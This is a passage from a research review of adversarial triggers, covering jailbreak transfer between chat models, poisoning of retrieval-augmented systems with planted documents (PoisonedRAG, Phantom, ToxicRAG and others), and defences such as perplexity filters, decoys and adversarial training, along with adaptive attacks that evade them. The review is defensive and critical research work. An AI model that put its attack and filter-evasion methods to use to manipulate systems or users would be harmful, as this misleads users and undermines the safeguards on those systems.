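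The researchers repeated the 2023 search with three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. For each set, they used 25 harmful requests to build three 20-token triggers. They then measured how much adding each trigger increased harmful replies, counting any decrease as zero.

The first version of the paper, from 2024, reported no mean rise in harmful answers on three preference-trained models, Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Falls were counted as zero and could not cancel out rises, so no trigger produced a net increase on these models. The test also favoured the attacker, because it used the same 25 requests as the search for triggers. Some triggers worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, neither of which had preference training. But OpenChat-3.5-7B, which also had no preference training, resisted them, so the type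 of training doesn't explain every result.

Building triggers on preference-trained models did not help. Triggers built on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. The search often produced triggers that failed even on their source models. Of three triggers built on both Llama 2 models together, two drew no harmful replies from either. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a trigger's failure on its own source model is little evidence about transfer. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and they claim only that this search can't be relied on to find a transferable trigger, not that none exists.

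But Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer of triggers from the 2023 method to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a commercial model with preference training. The triggers had little effect on GPT-4. Meade and colleagues give results on commercial models little weight because the companies may have blocked known triggers or added hidden filters. This is a good reason to distrust the failure on GPT-4 but a weaker reason to discount the success on GPT-3.5, since such defences would make success less likely. Preference training therefore doesn't guarantee protection against transferred triggers.

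The results differ from the 2023 findings partly because the studies counted success differently. The earlier researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a classifier that judges whether the reply is harmful. Harmless nonsense could therefore count as a success only in the earlier study.

### Explaining and predicting transfer

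Researchers have since moved from asking whether triggers transfer to asking which models they transfer between. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. They imagine two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently, as if one had rotated the other's internal coordinates. Any change to the text affects both networks equally. If an attacker instead adds a set of numbers δ to the internal representation, the effects are

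first network: w · δ  second network: w · (Qδ)

where w turns the representation into an output and Q is the rotation. With a random rotation, the second effect is as likely to help the model as to harm it, and it is usually tiny. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, an attack designed for the first network has, on average, about 1.2% as large an effect on the second.

It matters for transfer that a trigger is made of words. Wallace and colleagues' search uses BiDAF's embeddings, but it produces text that QANet can also process. When Gupta and colleagues attacked language models with learned embeddings that don't correspond to words, the attacks overwhelmingly failed on other models.

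The argument is limited because it assumes that the two networks respond identically to all text, and real models don't. Gupta and colleagues also built text triggers on pairs of vision-language models, which accept both images and text, and tested them without images on 14 others. A single trigger's success ranged from 0% to 100%, so text triggers can transfer but don't always. There were some signs that triggers worked better on models with the same underlying language model.

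Similarity between models accounts for some of this variation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They measured how similar each pair of models was by giving both models 10,000 harmless prompts and counting how many of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours were the same in both models' representations. They then tested 10,329 harmful prompts, made by applying 33 known methods to 313 requests, and checked whether a prompt's strength on one model in a pair predicted its success on the other.

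No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for it. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two became more similar, and attacks built on the imitator worked better on the original. This makes Meade and colleagues' results less reassuring, because an attacker may be able to train a closer substitute than the available open models.

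However, Angell and colleagues measure transfer as the chance that a prompt that works on the second model scored higher on the first than a prompt that fails on the second. This measure can be high even if very few prompts work on the second model. Most of the 33 methods also used techniques such as role-play and translation rather than optimised triggers. The main result averages the two directions for each pair, so it can't show when transfer works in only one direction.

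Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that triggers built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5, which was easier to break, than triggers built on Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. They built 10,000 triggers for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tested them on requests the search had not used.

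Their explanation involves a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. A trigger was more likely to work if it moved a request further against this direction. When they tested triggers on new requests to the same model, the size of this shift was the strongest predictor of success in three of the four models. For Vicuna, the request's own position along the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests had little effect.

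There is less evidence for transfer between models. Ball and colleagues analysed only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, in versions with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, a push one standard deviation stronger than average was associated with nearly four times the odds of success. In the other direction, they found no significant predictors, probably because so few triggers worked. When they changed the search to favour a stronger push, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but this was transfer to other requests on the same model.

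The refusal direction can't explain the 2019 SQuAD results, because BiDAF and QANet were not trained to refuse anything. It may not explain much about chat models that answer from a passage either. A question like "Why did he walk?" is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it, and a planted trigger would have to change the content of the answer.

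## Triggers placed in retrieved documents

Many chat assistants look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so strangers can once again write text that the model will read. A RAG system has a collection of documents, a retriever that picks a few of them for each question, and a generative model that writes an answer from them. Developers use RAG because a model's training data goes out of date and models sometimes invent facts. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity as examples of RAG systems.

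The retriever computes one embedding for the whole question and one for each document, then scores each document:

score = E(question) · E(document)

The model receives the highest-scoring documents, often five. A document usually scores well if it is about the same subject as the question, whether or not it is true.

With retrieval, the attacker can again change a web page but not the model or the question, as in the 2019 experiments. An attacker can edit a Wikipedia article or put up a site that the collection later includes. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But the attacker's task is harder than in 2019, because a planted document must first rank among the top few, and the model then reads it alongside others that may contradict it.

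### Two conditions for success

The attack works only if the retriever selects the planted document and the answer then follows it. If the retriever selects the document for 80% of questions, and the answer follows it in 50% of those cases, the attack succeeds on 40% of questions.

A text can easily meet one condition and fail the other. Zou and colleagues planted five documents for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Their system used the Contriever retriever and Google's PaLM 2 model. They counted a reply as a success if it contained the target answer.

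| Content of the planted documents | Share that the retriever selected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Gibberish optimised for the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| Gibberish optimised for the target answer | 0% | 2% |
| A false claim | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by a false claim | 96% | 97% |

The gibberish in the third row most resembles the "why" trigger, but the retriever never selected it. The last row is PoisonedRAG, which needs no gradients. GPT-4 wrote the false claim, for example that Tim Cook had become head of OpenAI, and the researchers put the question in front of it because no text resembles a question more than the question itself. When they optimised this opening text with HotFlip instead, the success rate was the same. On a second dataset, HotpotQA, the false claim alone succeeded on every question, so PoisonedRAG relies on a plausible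 false claim rather than a trigger.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the number of planted documents. The attacker planted five documents per question and the model received five passages, so 96% of what it received was false and it rarely received the right answer. Later researchers who limited PoisonedRAG to one planted document per question measured success rates of 30% to 48% on Natural Questions, although they also used different models and stricter judging.

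### One document for many questions

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, built a document that works on any question containing a chosen word, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity. The first part of the document makes the retriever select it for those questions and ignore it for others. A HotFlip search lowers this loss, averaged over a set of questions:

sim(d, q) − sim(d, q + word)

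Here d is the planted document, q is a question without the word, and sim is the retriever's score. If the document scores 0.4 without the word and 0.9 with it, the loss is −0.5. The search was necessary because the retriever never selected a document that only repeated the word.

The rest of the document is a hidden instruction and, for models that would ignore or refuse it, a string of optimised tokens. The search for these tokens also covers many questions at once, so it produces a universal trigger for questions containing the word.

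The researchers tested the attack on a collection of more than eight million passages, with 25 questions for each word and three runs. They got four open models to give a hostile opinion of the company or person named 80% to 96% of the time. They also tried to make the model insult or threaten the user. The instruction alone never worked, but with optimised tokens added, Vicuna-7B produced insults in 52% of trials and Llama3-8B produced death threats in 28%, according to the researchers' own reading of the replies.

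Chaudhari and colleagues found insults easier to obtain than threats, which they attribute to the models' safety training. But the two published figures come from different models, so the difference could come from the model, the attack's aim, or both. Both figures were also measured with only one trigger word, "BMW".

### One document for one question

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly returned to attacking one question at a time, but with only one planted document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated and the target answer as current.

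In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) starts with the passage that the retriever already ranks first for a question. A gradient search changes some of the words while keeping the passage fluent, and a language model then adds a sentence containing the false answer. The word changes help the passage keep a high rank, because the added sentence changes the embedding of the whole passage. When Qian added such a sentence to the original passage, the passage stayed in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions. With the changed wording, it stayed there for 84.6%.

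Qian tested 3,452 questions on a system that used Contriever to search 361,000 passages and Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer. The model received only the top five passages, which included the planted one for 76.8% of questions. GPT-4 judged that the reply endorsed the target answer for 57.5% of questions, which suggests that the model followed the planted passage about three-quarters of the time when it was retrieved (57.5/76.8). Counting every reply that contained the target answer, whether or not it endorsed it, would have raised the 57.5% to 68.9%.

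That calculation assumes that the model never endorsed the target answer for any other reason, which is doubtful. When Qian left out the false sentence, GPT-4 still classified 21.3% of replies as endorsing the target. If that is the background rate, the false sentence added only about 36 percentage points. The success rate also fell to 41.5% in a larger collection of 21 million passages, where the planted document reached the top ten for 74.2% of questions.

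Despite its name, *ToxicRAG* aims for false answers rather than toxic ones. It reports higher success rates, but on a much easier test. The attacker uses a language model to write an account claiming that experts once accepted the correct answer, but new evidence overturned it and several authorities now agree on the false one. One example claims that newly found studio contracts show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Mr. Willoughby in *Sense and Sensibility*. The attacker needs no access to the retriever or the question-answering model.

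On 100 questions from Natural Questions, four small open models adopted the false answer 86% to 91% of the time, as judged by a language model. But the collection held 100 planted passages and only 115 to 127 genuine ones, so the retriever could hardly avoid selecting false documents, and the experiment barely tests the first condition. In a larger test with 9,139 genuine web passages, a planted document reached the top five for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%.

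The experiment is more informative about the second condition. With PoisonedRAG's method, a planted document ranked first for 90% of the questions from Natural Questions, but the attack succeeded on only 30% to 46%. With ToxicRAG's method, a planted document ranked first for only 47%, but the success rate was about twice PoisonedRAG's or more. The better version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 73% to 77%. These models seem more likely to give the attacker's answer when a document explains why the old answer is wrong than when it only states the new one, even if the document ranks lower. The comparison is approximate because the rankings count documents planted for other questions and the methods may not have been tested on the same 100 questions.

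In *NeuroGenPoisoning*, Zhu, Fiondella and colleagues (2025) tested only the second condition, giving planted passages directly to the model. They identified the internal units that respond most strongly to misleading text, then evolved passages that activate those units. For LLaMA-2-7B on SQuAD 2.0, the share of candidate passages that produced the false answer rose from 41% to 94%. The attack's success rate against a RAG system would also depend on how often the retriever selected such a passage. If it did so for half of all questions, the attack would succeed on about 47%, and perhaps fewer if genuine passages appeared beside it.

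### Evasive answers and shared prompts

An attacker can also make a system useless without making it produce false statements. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) plant one document per question that suggests the sources conflict. The model then discusses the subject fluently but gives no definite answer. This looks like proper caution, so a user may blame a gap in the collection and not suspect an attack.

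The tests covered three open models and three datasets, using 100 questions from each dataset that the system had answered properly before the attack. With the GTR-base retriever, the planted document reached the top five for 94% to 99% of questions, and 80% to 98% of replies were evasive in the way the attacker intended. Giving the model more genuine passages didn't weaken the attack. With the Contriever retriever, Llama-2-7B's rate of evasive replies rose from 96.7% with four passages to 98.9% with ten.

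A language model scored how useful each reply was, and the search used the same kind of score to improve the documents. The attack may therefore have exploited the scorer's biases, much as the masking defence for chatbots performed best according to the classifier it used. Zhang and colleagues reduce this concern by checking the scores against human ratings and other judge models.

In *AIP*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) instead alter the text that accompanies the question. People share ready-made prompts on sites such as GitHub and Reddit, and others add them to their own questions. The researchers wrote prompts that look helpful but steer the retriever towards five planted documents whenever the question is about a chosen topic. In one case the topic was parasites, and the planted documents promoted a particular drug.

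The attack counted as successful when the system gave the intended response to a reworded question on the topic. It succeeded 95.2% of the time on a medical collection, 91.7% on shopping and 93.6% on films. These tests were probably small, since the medical rate matches 20 out of 21, and the rival attacks' medical rates of 28.6% and 23.8% match 6 and 5 out of 21. The attack also depends on users copying the prompt. They have some reason to copy it, because the system answered 60% of unrelated medical questions correctly with the prompt, compared with 44% when the question only included a phrase such as "cost-effective".

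### How universal these attacks are, and what they aim for

The success rates in the table use different criteria and collections, so they don't rank the attacks.

| Attack | Planted documents | Questions it covers | Intended answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | 5 | One | False | 97% |
| Phantom, Chaudhari and colleagues | 1 | Any containing a chosen word | Insult or threat | 52% or 28% |
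| SilentRetrieval, Qian | 1 | One | False | 57.5% |
| *ToxicRAG* | 1 | One | False | 61–91% |
| DEJA, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | One | Evasive | 80–98% |
| AIP, Chaturvedi and colleagues | 5, plus a shared prompt | One topic | Promotional or misleading | 92–95% |

Only Phantom combines wide coverage with hateful or violent answers, and its tests used models from 2024 or earlier. The later attacks in the table aim for false, misleading or evasive answers. One reason may be that an attack has to overcome a model's safety training to produce a threat, whereas the model may repeat a false claim simply because it appears in the retrieved document.

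An attack on one question can also work on rewordings of it, because the retriever matches meaning as well as wording. This can give it a wider reach than Jia and Liang's distracting sentences had. Zhang and colleagues' documents produced evasive replies to 96.7% of Natural Questions, and to 91.3% when the questions were reworded. Qian used a harder test, which counted an attack as successful only if the model endorsed the false answer through three rewordings of the question. The attack succeeded for 38.9% of questions. These attacks are still much narrower than a trigger for every "why" question.

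### Tests on products

Chaudhari and colleagues demonstrated their attack on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions from files on the user's own computer. They knew which generative model it used but not which retriever, so they built their documents using the retriever Contriever. In one test, they added a document to the application's default collection about gaming, and the application answered a question mentioning Xbox with a hostile opinion of the console. In the other, they added a document to a collection of Enron emails, and a question containing the word "credit" made the application print the emails it had retrieved. They reported the attack to NVIDIA.

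These tests show that a planted document can control a real product even when the attacker has not seen its retriever. They do not show how often this works, because the researchers describe individual examples and give no success rate. The researchers themselves added the documents to the collections, and they did not try to get insults or threats from ChatRTX.

Other researchers tested commercial components in systems they had built. Qian took documents made for Contriever and rebuilt the index with embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, which put the planted document in the top ten for 64.7% and 57.2% of questions. Chaturvedi and colleagues' attack worked with GPT-4 and, somewhat less often, with Gemini. These experiments did not test whether a public search engine would find the attacker's page, index it and rank it above competing pages. Qian also asked people whether planted passages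 would survive an editor's review. They thought 78% of the fluent passages probably would, compared with 12% of the gibberish ones, but nobody submitted the passages to a real editor.

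## Detecting triggers and screening answers

A developer can try to catch a trigger before the model reads the passage, or check the answer before anyone sees it. Checking the passage means looking for text that is unusual or affects the model in an unusual way, so it works best on gibberish like the 2019 triggers. Checking the answer works no matter how natural the trigger sounds, but only if the answer itself looks harmful.

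### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter scores a text with a language model and flags it if the score is above a threshold. If the model gives three tokens of an ordinary phrase probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.001, or 10. Three tokens of gibberish with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 have a perplexity of 10,000. Any threshold between the two scores would flag the gibberish but not the ordinary phrase.

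A short trigger is harder to find in a long passage. If 250 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 40 and ten trigger tokens have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 49, and many harmless passages would score higher. A windowed filter scores the text a few tokens at a time and flags it if any window is above the threshold. However, it may flag a long harmless passage by mistake because one of its many windows contains something odd, such as a list of foreign names.

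Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on 20-token triggers that make chat models comply with harmful requests. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among harmful requests without triggers. Each filter let through at most 1% of the requests with triggers on each of five models.

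The filters also flagged ordinary instructions, 6.3% of them on average with the plain filter and 8.9% with the windowed one. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject so many ordinary requests, and suggest passing flagged text to other defences instead. The problem would be worse if triggers were rare. If one passage in 10,000 contained a trigger and the 6.3% rate also held for passages, the plain filter would flag about 630 ordinary passages for every trigger it caught.

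*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which considers filters for emails that an assistant retrieves, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. Perplexity filters failed to catch the documents that Zhang and colleagues planted to provoke evasive answers, and on financial questions the legitimate text had higher perplexity than the planted text.

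Other researchers have tried to make the filters more precise. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, trained a classifier on a text's perplexity and its length in tokens. It eliminated the false alarms and caught most of the attacks in their test set. Length would probably help less with web pages, since a ten-token trigger hardly changes a page's length. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a filter that judges each token separately, so a question-answering system could delete only the suspicious words from a passage.

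An attacker who knows about the filter can search for triggers with lower perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this by minimising

(1 − α) × loss for the target answer + α × loss for perplexity

where α sets how much the search cares about perplexity. With α = 0.1, the triggers almost always passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and the 20-token triggers had become much less effective. Ten-token triggers were a better compromise. They succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, so at most 32% could have done both. Jain and colleagues attribute this partly to the weakness of the search methods available in 2023, and leave open whether better ones would defeat the filter.

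### Triggers that read more naturally

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) searched for fluent triggers from the start. They point out that some of the 2019 triggers are easy to spot even without a language model. The words in one trigger for film reviews had an average frequency of 14 in the dataset, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews.

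Their search uses a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. It follows the gradient to adjust these numbers, and doesn't choose the words one at a time. The numbers have to stay close to their starting values, because the generator produces unnatural text when they move too far. The program repeats this from 256 starting points and picks the phrase with the lowest value of

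classifier's accuracy + 0.05 × GPT-2's average loss per token

GPT-2's average loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. In an invented example, a phrase that cuts accuracy to 0.20 and has a loss of 7 scores 0.55, which is better than the 0.60 for a phrase that cuts accuracy to 0.10 but has a loss of 10.

One of the triggers, "combined energy efficiency", reduced a classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%. An eight-word trigger reduced it to 8.6%, compared with 2.9% for one of the same length found by the 2019 method, so the natural triggers were somewhat weaker. On the inference task, they had a lower average perplexity than the genuine text, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag a large share of genuine sentences.

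People noticed natural triggers more often than those perplexity scores suggest. They judged text with a natural trigger to be natural in 44% of ratings, compared with 23% for text with a 2019 trigger and 83% for genuine text. A reader therefore has a fair chance of noticing something wrong, but a question-answering system normally answers without anyone reading the passage first.

*Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trade-off for triggers that BERT filled in one word at a time. On short film reviews, these triggers succeeded 74% to 80% of the time, compared with 84% to 89% for the 2019 method, but 79% of judgements rated them more natural. However, some of them contain opinion words such as "amazing" and "unfunny". Song and colleagues had excluded such words so that the trigger wouldn't change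 the review's meaning.

These triggers were all for classifiers. A trigger for a reading comprehension model is harder to disguise because it has to contain the target answer. An attacker could write a fluent sentence around "to kill american people", but the phrase would still stand out in a passage about Tesla's exercise. A harmless-looking target such as "new york" would be much easier to hide.

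### When the trigger is an ordinary insult

*Universal Adversarial Triggers*, from May 2026, makes triggers more natural by restricting the search to words that fit common patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun, and by penalising high perplexity. One resulting trigger is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The table shows a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews with various three-word phrases in front of them.

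| Words added to the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| "bad bad bad", written by hand | 0.38 |
| Best phrase from a random search | 0.11 |
| Best phrase from the 2019 gradient search | 0.09 |
| Random search with word patterns and perplexity | 0.09 |
| Gradient search with word patterns and perplexity | 0.04 |

A random search, which tries words from the vocabulary and keeps those that raise the loss most, did almost as well as the gradient-based 2019 method, and repeating "bad" three times made the classifier wrong on most of the reviews. But when Song and colleagues banned opinion words, the gradient search reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 19%, while the best of 256 random three-word strings left it at 49%. The results probably differ because random search works well when the vocabulary contains many negative words, though the two studies may also have tried different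 numbers of random phrases.

It is doubtful whether such text is adversarial, because an adversarial change should mislead the model without changing the right answer. If a review opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then praises the film, a reader might reasonably take the praise as sarcasm. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* reports no test of how people read the altered reviews. Still, three words shouldn't outweigh a detailed recommendation. A classifier in which they almost always do gives too much weight to strong words, and anyone can exploit that weakness without a search.

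The low perplexity of these triggers is therefore weak evidence that attackers can hide a trigger in normal text. An insult passes a perplexity filter because people often write insults. For question answering, the fair comparison is between the trigger and the target answer inserted alone.

The same study retrained the classifier to make it more resistant to triggers. In each of 100 rounds, a program found new triggers, added them to training reviews and trained the classifier again. The study's summary reports that accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48, while its results table gives a rise from 0.03 to 0.49 on negative reviews. The two starting figures may come from different triggers, since 0.12 is also the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews with the natural triggers. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 0.82 to 0.84. But the retrained classifier still got about half of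 the attacked reviews wrong, and the test covered only short phrases at the start of film reviews.

### Decoy words in a classifier

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) proposed a defence specifically against trigger searches. DARCY plants decoy words in a text classifier so that an attacker's search will find them.

1. A program picks decoy words for each label, such as "queen gambit" for positive film reviews.
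2. It adds them to some negative reviews, labels these as positive and trains the classifier on them along with the ordinary reviews.
3. It trains a second model, the detector, to recognise from the classifier's last layer when a text contains a decoy or something that affects the classifier in a similar way.

The developer in effect builds a backdoor into their own classifier. An attacker searching for words that make negative reviews look positive will tend to find the decoys or similar words, because these reduce the loss easily. The detector then flags any text containing the resulting trigger.

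DARCY detected up to 99% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about the decoys, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of ordinary texts in most cases. Le and colleagues then tested better-informed attackers. When their trigger search skipped the 20 highest-ranked words at each step, one decoy per label caught only 2% to 51% of attacks on BERT, depending on the task, while five caught 85% to 100%. An attacker who built an imitation of the detector could reduce detection to almost zero when there was one decoy, but ten decoys still caught more than 98% of attacks. Only attackers with access to the real detector could sharply reduce detection regardless of the number of decoys.

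Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, designed an adaptive attack, IndisUAT, to exploit this weakness. It looks for triggers that mislead the classifier but keep the detector's response close to its response to ordinary text. They describe the attack as black-box, although the search uses the detector's output. The table shows how often DARCY, with five decoys per label, detected triggers of the 2019 kind and those from IndisUAT. The CNN and RNN are older classifier designs.

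| Task | CNN | RNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, first dataset | 99.5% → 1.7% | 100% → 36.1% | 91.7% → 49.8% |
| Film reviews, second dataset | 100% → 8.2% | 94.3% → 53.5% | 89.4% → 100% |
| Opinion or fact | 99.8% → 9.2% | 94.0% → 48.5% | 85.0% → 57.6% |
| News topics | 100% → 6.4% | 100% → 28.6% | 91.1% → 32.4% |

In the second row, DARCY caught 100% of the attacks on BERT but also flagged every ordinary review, so the result is not a success. Its 53.5% on the RNN is nearly as unhelpful, since the false-alarm rate was 50.9%. On the CNN, DARCY missed more than 90% of attacks in every task, and the classifier's accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 33.2%.

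Peng and colleagues also measured many more false alarms than Le and colleagues had, even with the 2019 triggers. The rates ranged from 1.6% to 41.3% and were below 2% in only one of the twelve tests. Using more decoys doesn't solve the problem, because adding 50 reduced the CNN's own accuracy by about 35%.

Recent evaluations have found that published defences can fail almost completely against attacks that lack the feature they look for. DARCY failed this way on the CNN, and in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks.

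The DARCY results do not apply directly to question answering, because DARCY protects text classifiers. Peng and colleagues tested triggers on SQuAD, but the reading comprehension models they used had no DARCY protection. Their figure for "why" questions on BiDAF is the same as the one Wallace and colleagues reported in 2019.

DARCY would also be difficult to adapt to reading comprehension, because it plants decoys for each label and the possible answers in reading comprehension change with every passage. An attacker can also avoid the decoys by building a trigger on a different model. Le and colleagues found that, on three of four datasets, decoys carried over to some extent when an attacker copied a protected classifier by querying it. But a model trained independently on SQuAD would contain no decoys.

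### Adversarial documents

Checking documents in a RAG system is a different problem, because most attacks on retrieval use plausible false claims rather than gibberish or text produced by gradient search. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) instead describes a method that checks how documents affect the model that reads them. The method needs some trusted documents but no examples of attacks.

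Levi asked Llama 3.1 8B to summarise up to ten sets of five trusted documents. For each summary, he recorded the activity in the model's last layer, an embedding of the summary and a measure of the model's uncertainty while writing it. He then replaced one or more of the five documents with false ones from PoisonedRAG and asked for a new summary. A statistical test for outliers flagged the set if any of the three measures was far from its usual range.

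The test used questions from HotpotQA and 2,496 sets of documents, each with at least one false document. The method failed to detect 486 of these sets, or 19.5%, both when the model wrote a summary and when it answered the targeted question, so the defender doesn't need to know which question the attacker is targeting. That would be useful for a search engine, which can't predict what people will ask.

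The study is preliminary, and its biggest gap is that Levi did not measure false alarms. A detector that flags 80% of bad sets is of little use if it also flags half of the good ones. Levi suggests that the method works partly by detecting contradictions between documents, so false alarms seem likely when honest sources disagree. A correct news report that contradicts four older pages might look like an attack. The method also needs trusted documents on the same subject for comparison. Levi tested only one kind of attack and did not test an attacker who knew about the detector.

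### Screening the answer

A system can also check the answer before showing it or reading it aloud. For reading comprehension models this takes little compute, since the answer is usually a few words long. The check doesn't depend on how the attacker made the trigger, so it would catch "to kill american people" whether the words around it were gibberish or a fluent sentence. Mehrabi and colleagues' masking defence starts with a check of this kind on a chatbot's reply.

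The simplest screen is a list of forbidden phrases, but an attacker can avoid it by putting a different violent phrase into the same trigger, as Wallace and colleagues did with the "why" trigger. A general classifier for violent or hateful language would be harder to avoid, but it would still let through the other target answers from 2019, such as "new york", which is an ordinary answer to a "where" question. Checking that the answer is a place wouldn't help either, because the triggers work partly by offering an answer of the right type.

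The screen can also block correct answers. If someone asks why John Wilkes Booth went to Ford's Theatre, the right answer is "to kill Abraham Lincoln", which has almost the same form as the attacker's phrase. A screen that checks only the answer has little basis for blocking one and allowing the other. A history website or a news service would often have this problem. A less strict screen would block fewer correct answers but miss more of the planted threats.

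A screen that also uses the question could do better, because it could check whether the answer fits. It could accept a plan to kill Lincoln as the reason for Booth's visit and flag a plan to kill Americans as the reason Tesla went for a walk. But the attacker can choose a false answer that fits the questions people are likely to ask, such as a wrong birthplace for a singer. To catch that, the screen has to have the right answer already or look it up in a source the attacker hasn't edited.

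The system also needs a fallback after it blocks an answer. If a reading comprehension model returns its next-best span, that may be another piece of the inserted text, such as "american people". Deleting the whole sentence and running the model again would avoid this, and might recover "exercise" as the reason for Tesla's walk. In the passage about Booth, however, the same step would delete the correct answer. If the system gives no answer, the user does not see the threat, but the attacker has still prevented the user from getting an answer from the page.

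## Building models that resist triggers

Filters and answer screens leave the model unchanged. A developer can also try to build a model that is less likely to return inserted text as its answer, though this usually makes the model less accurate or slower.

### Training on attacked passages

Adversarial training adds attacked passages to the training data, each labelled with the true answer. Choosing an answer from the inserted text raises the loss, so the model learns to avoid that text. But it can do this using any cue that identifies the inserted text, even a superficial one. Jia and Liang found that their model relied on the inserted sentence's position and the usual fake answers.

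Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both cues. They placed each distracting sentence at a random position in the passage and drew its fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the right type. Passages with a distracting sentence made up 20% of the training data. The table shows the F1 of an ELMo-based BiDAF model after three kinds of training.

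| Training data | No attack | Sentence at end | Sentence at start | Sentence at random | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and varied sentences | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The varied sentences raised F1 under attack by about 35 points, wherever the distracting sentence appeared, and lowered it by about one point on ordinary passages. Wang and Bansal recovered most of that point by also marking in the model's input which words had a synonym or antonym in the question or passage.

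All these tests used sentences that repeat most of the question with a few words changed. Protection against other kinds of sentence is less complete. Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021), in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, attacked a multilingual version of BERT with four kinds of added sentence. The strongest kept the names in the question and gave a random false answer. In English, it cut average F1 from 52.1 to 17.2. Training on the same kind of sentence raised F1 to 38.0, and training on two of the other kinds raised it to 34.1 and 36.1. Training on the fourth kind, which kept the names but gave no answer, raised it to only 25.5.

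Training a model on several attacks together can make it more resistant. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020), training RoBERTa on four attacks at once improved its results against all four but slightly lowered its results on ordinary questions. The training data still needs to include ordinary examples. *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) reports that training one model only on attacked passages lowered its score on ordinary examples from 42.5% to 41.0%.

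None of these studies trained models on universal triggers. If a developer added the "why" trigger to the training passages, the model could just learn never to answer "to kill american people", and an attacker could then put another phrase in the same trigger. Training on many different triggers should teach the model more, but an attacker can run a new search against the retrained model or a copy of it. The film-review classifier retrained in 2026 still failed about half the time.

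Jia and Liang considered it infeasible to keep generating new attacks during training when each attack is slow to build. Universal triggers reduce this problem for developers because one search produces text for thousands of passages, so repeating it takes much less computation than repeating a separate search for every question.

### Matching every part of the question

A trigger usually matches the question word and little else in the question. In *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, Chen and Durrett (2020) built a four-step model that looks for support in the passage for each part of the question.

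1. Language-analysis programs split the question and the passage into actions and the people, things, times and reasons attached to them. They also link different expressions for the same thing, such as "Super Bowl 50" and "the game".
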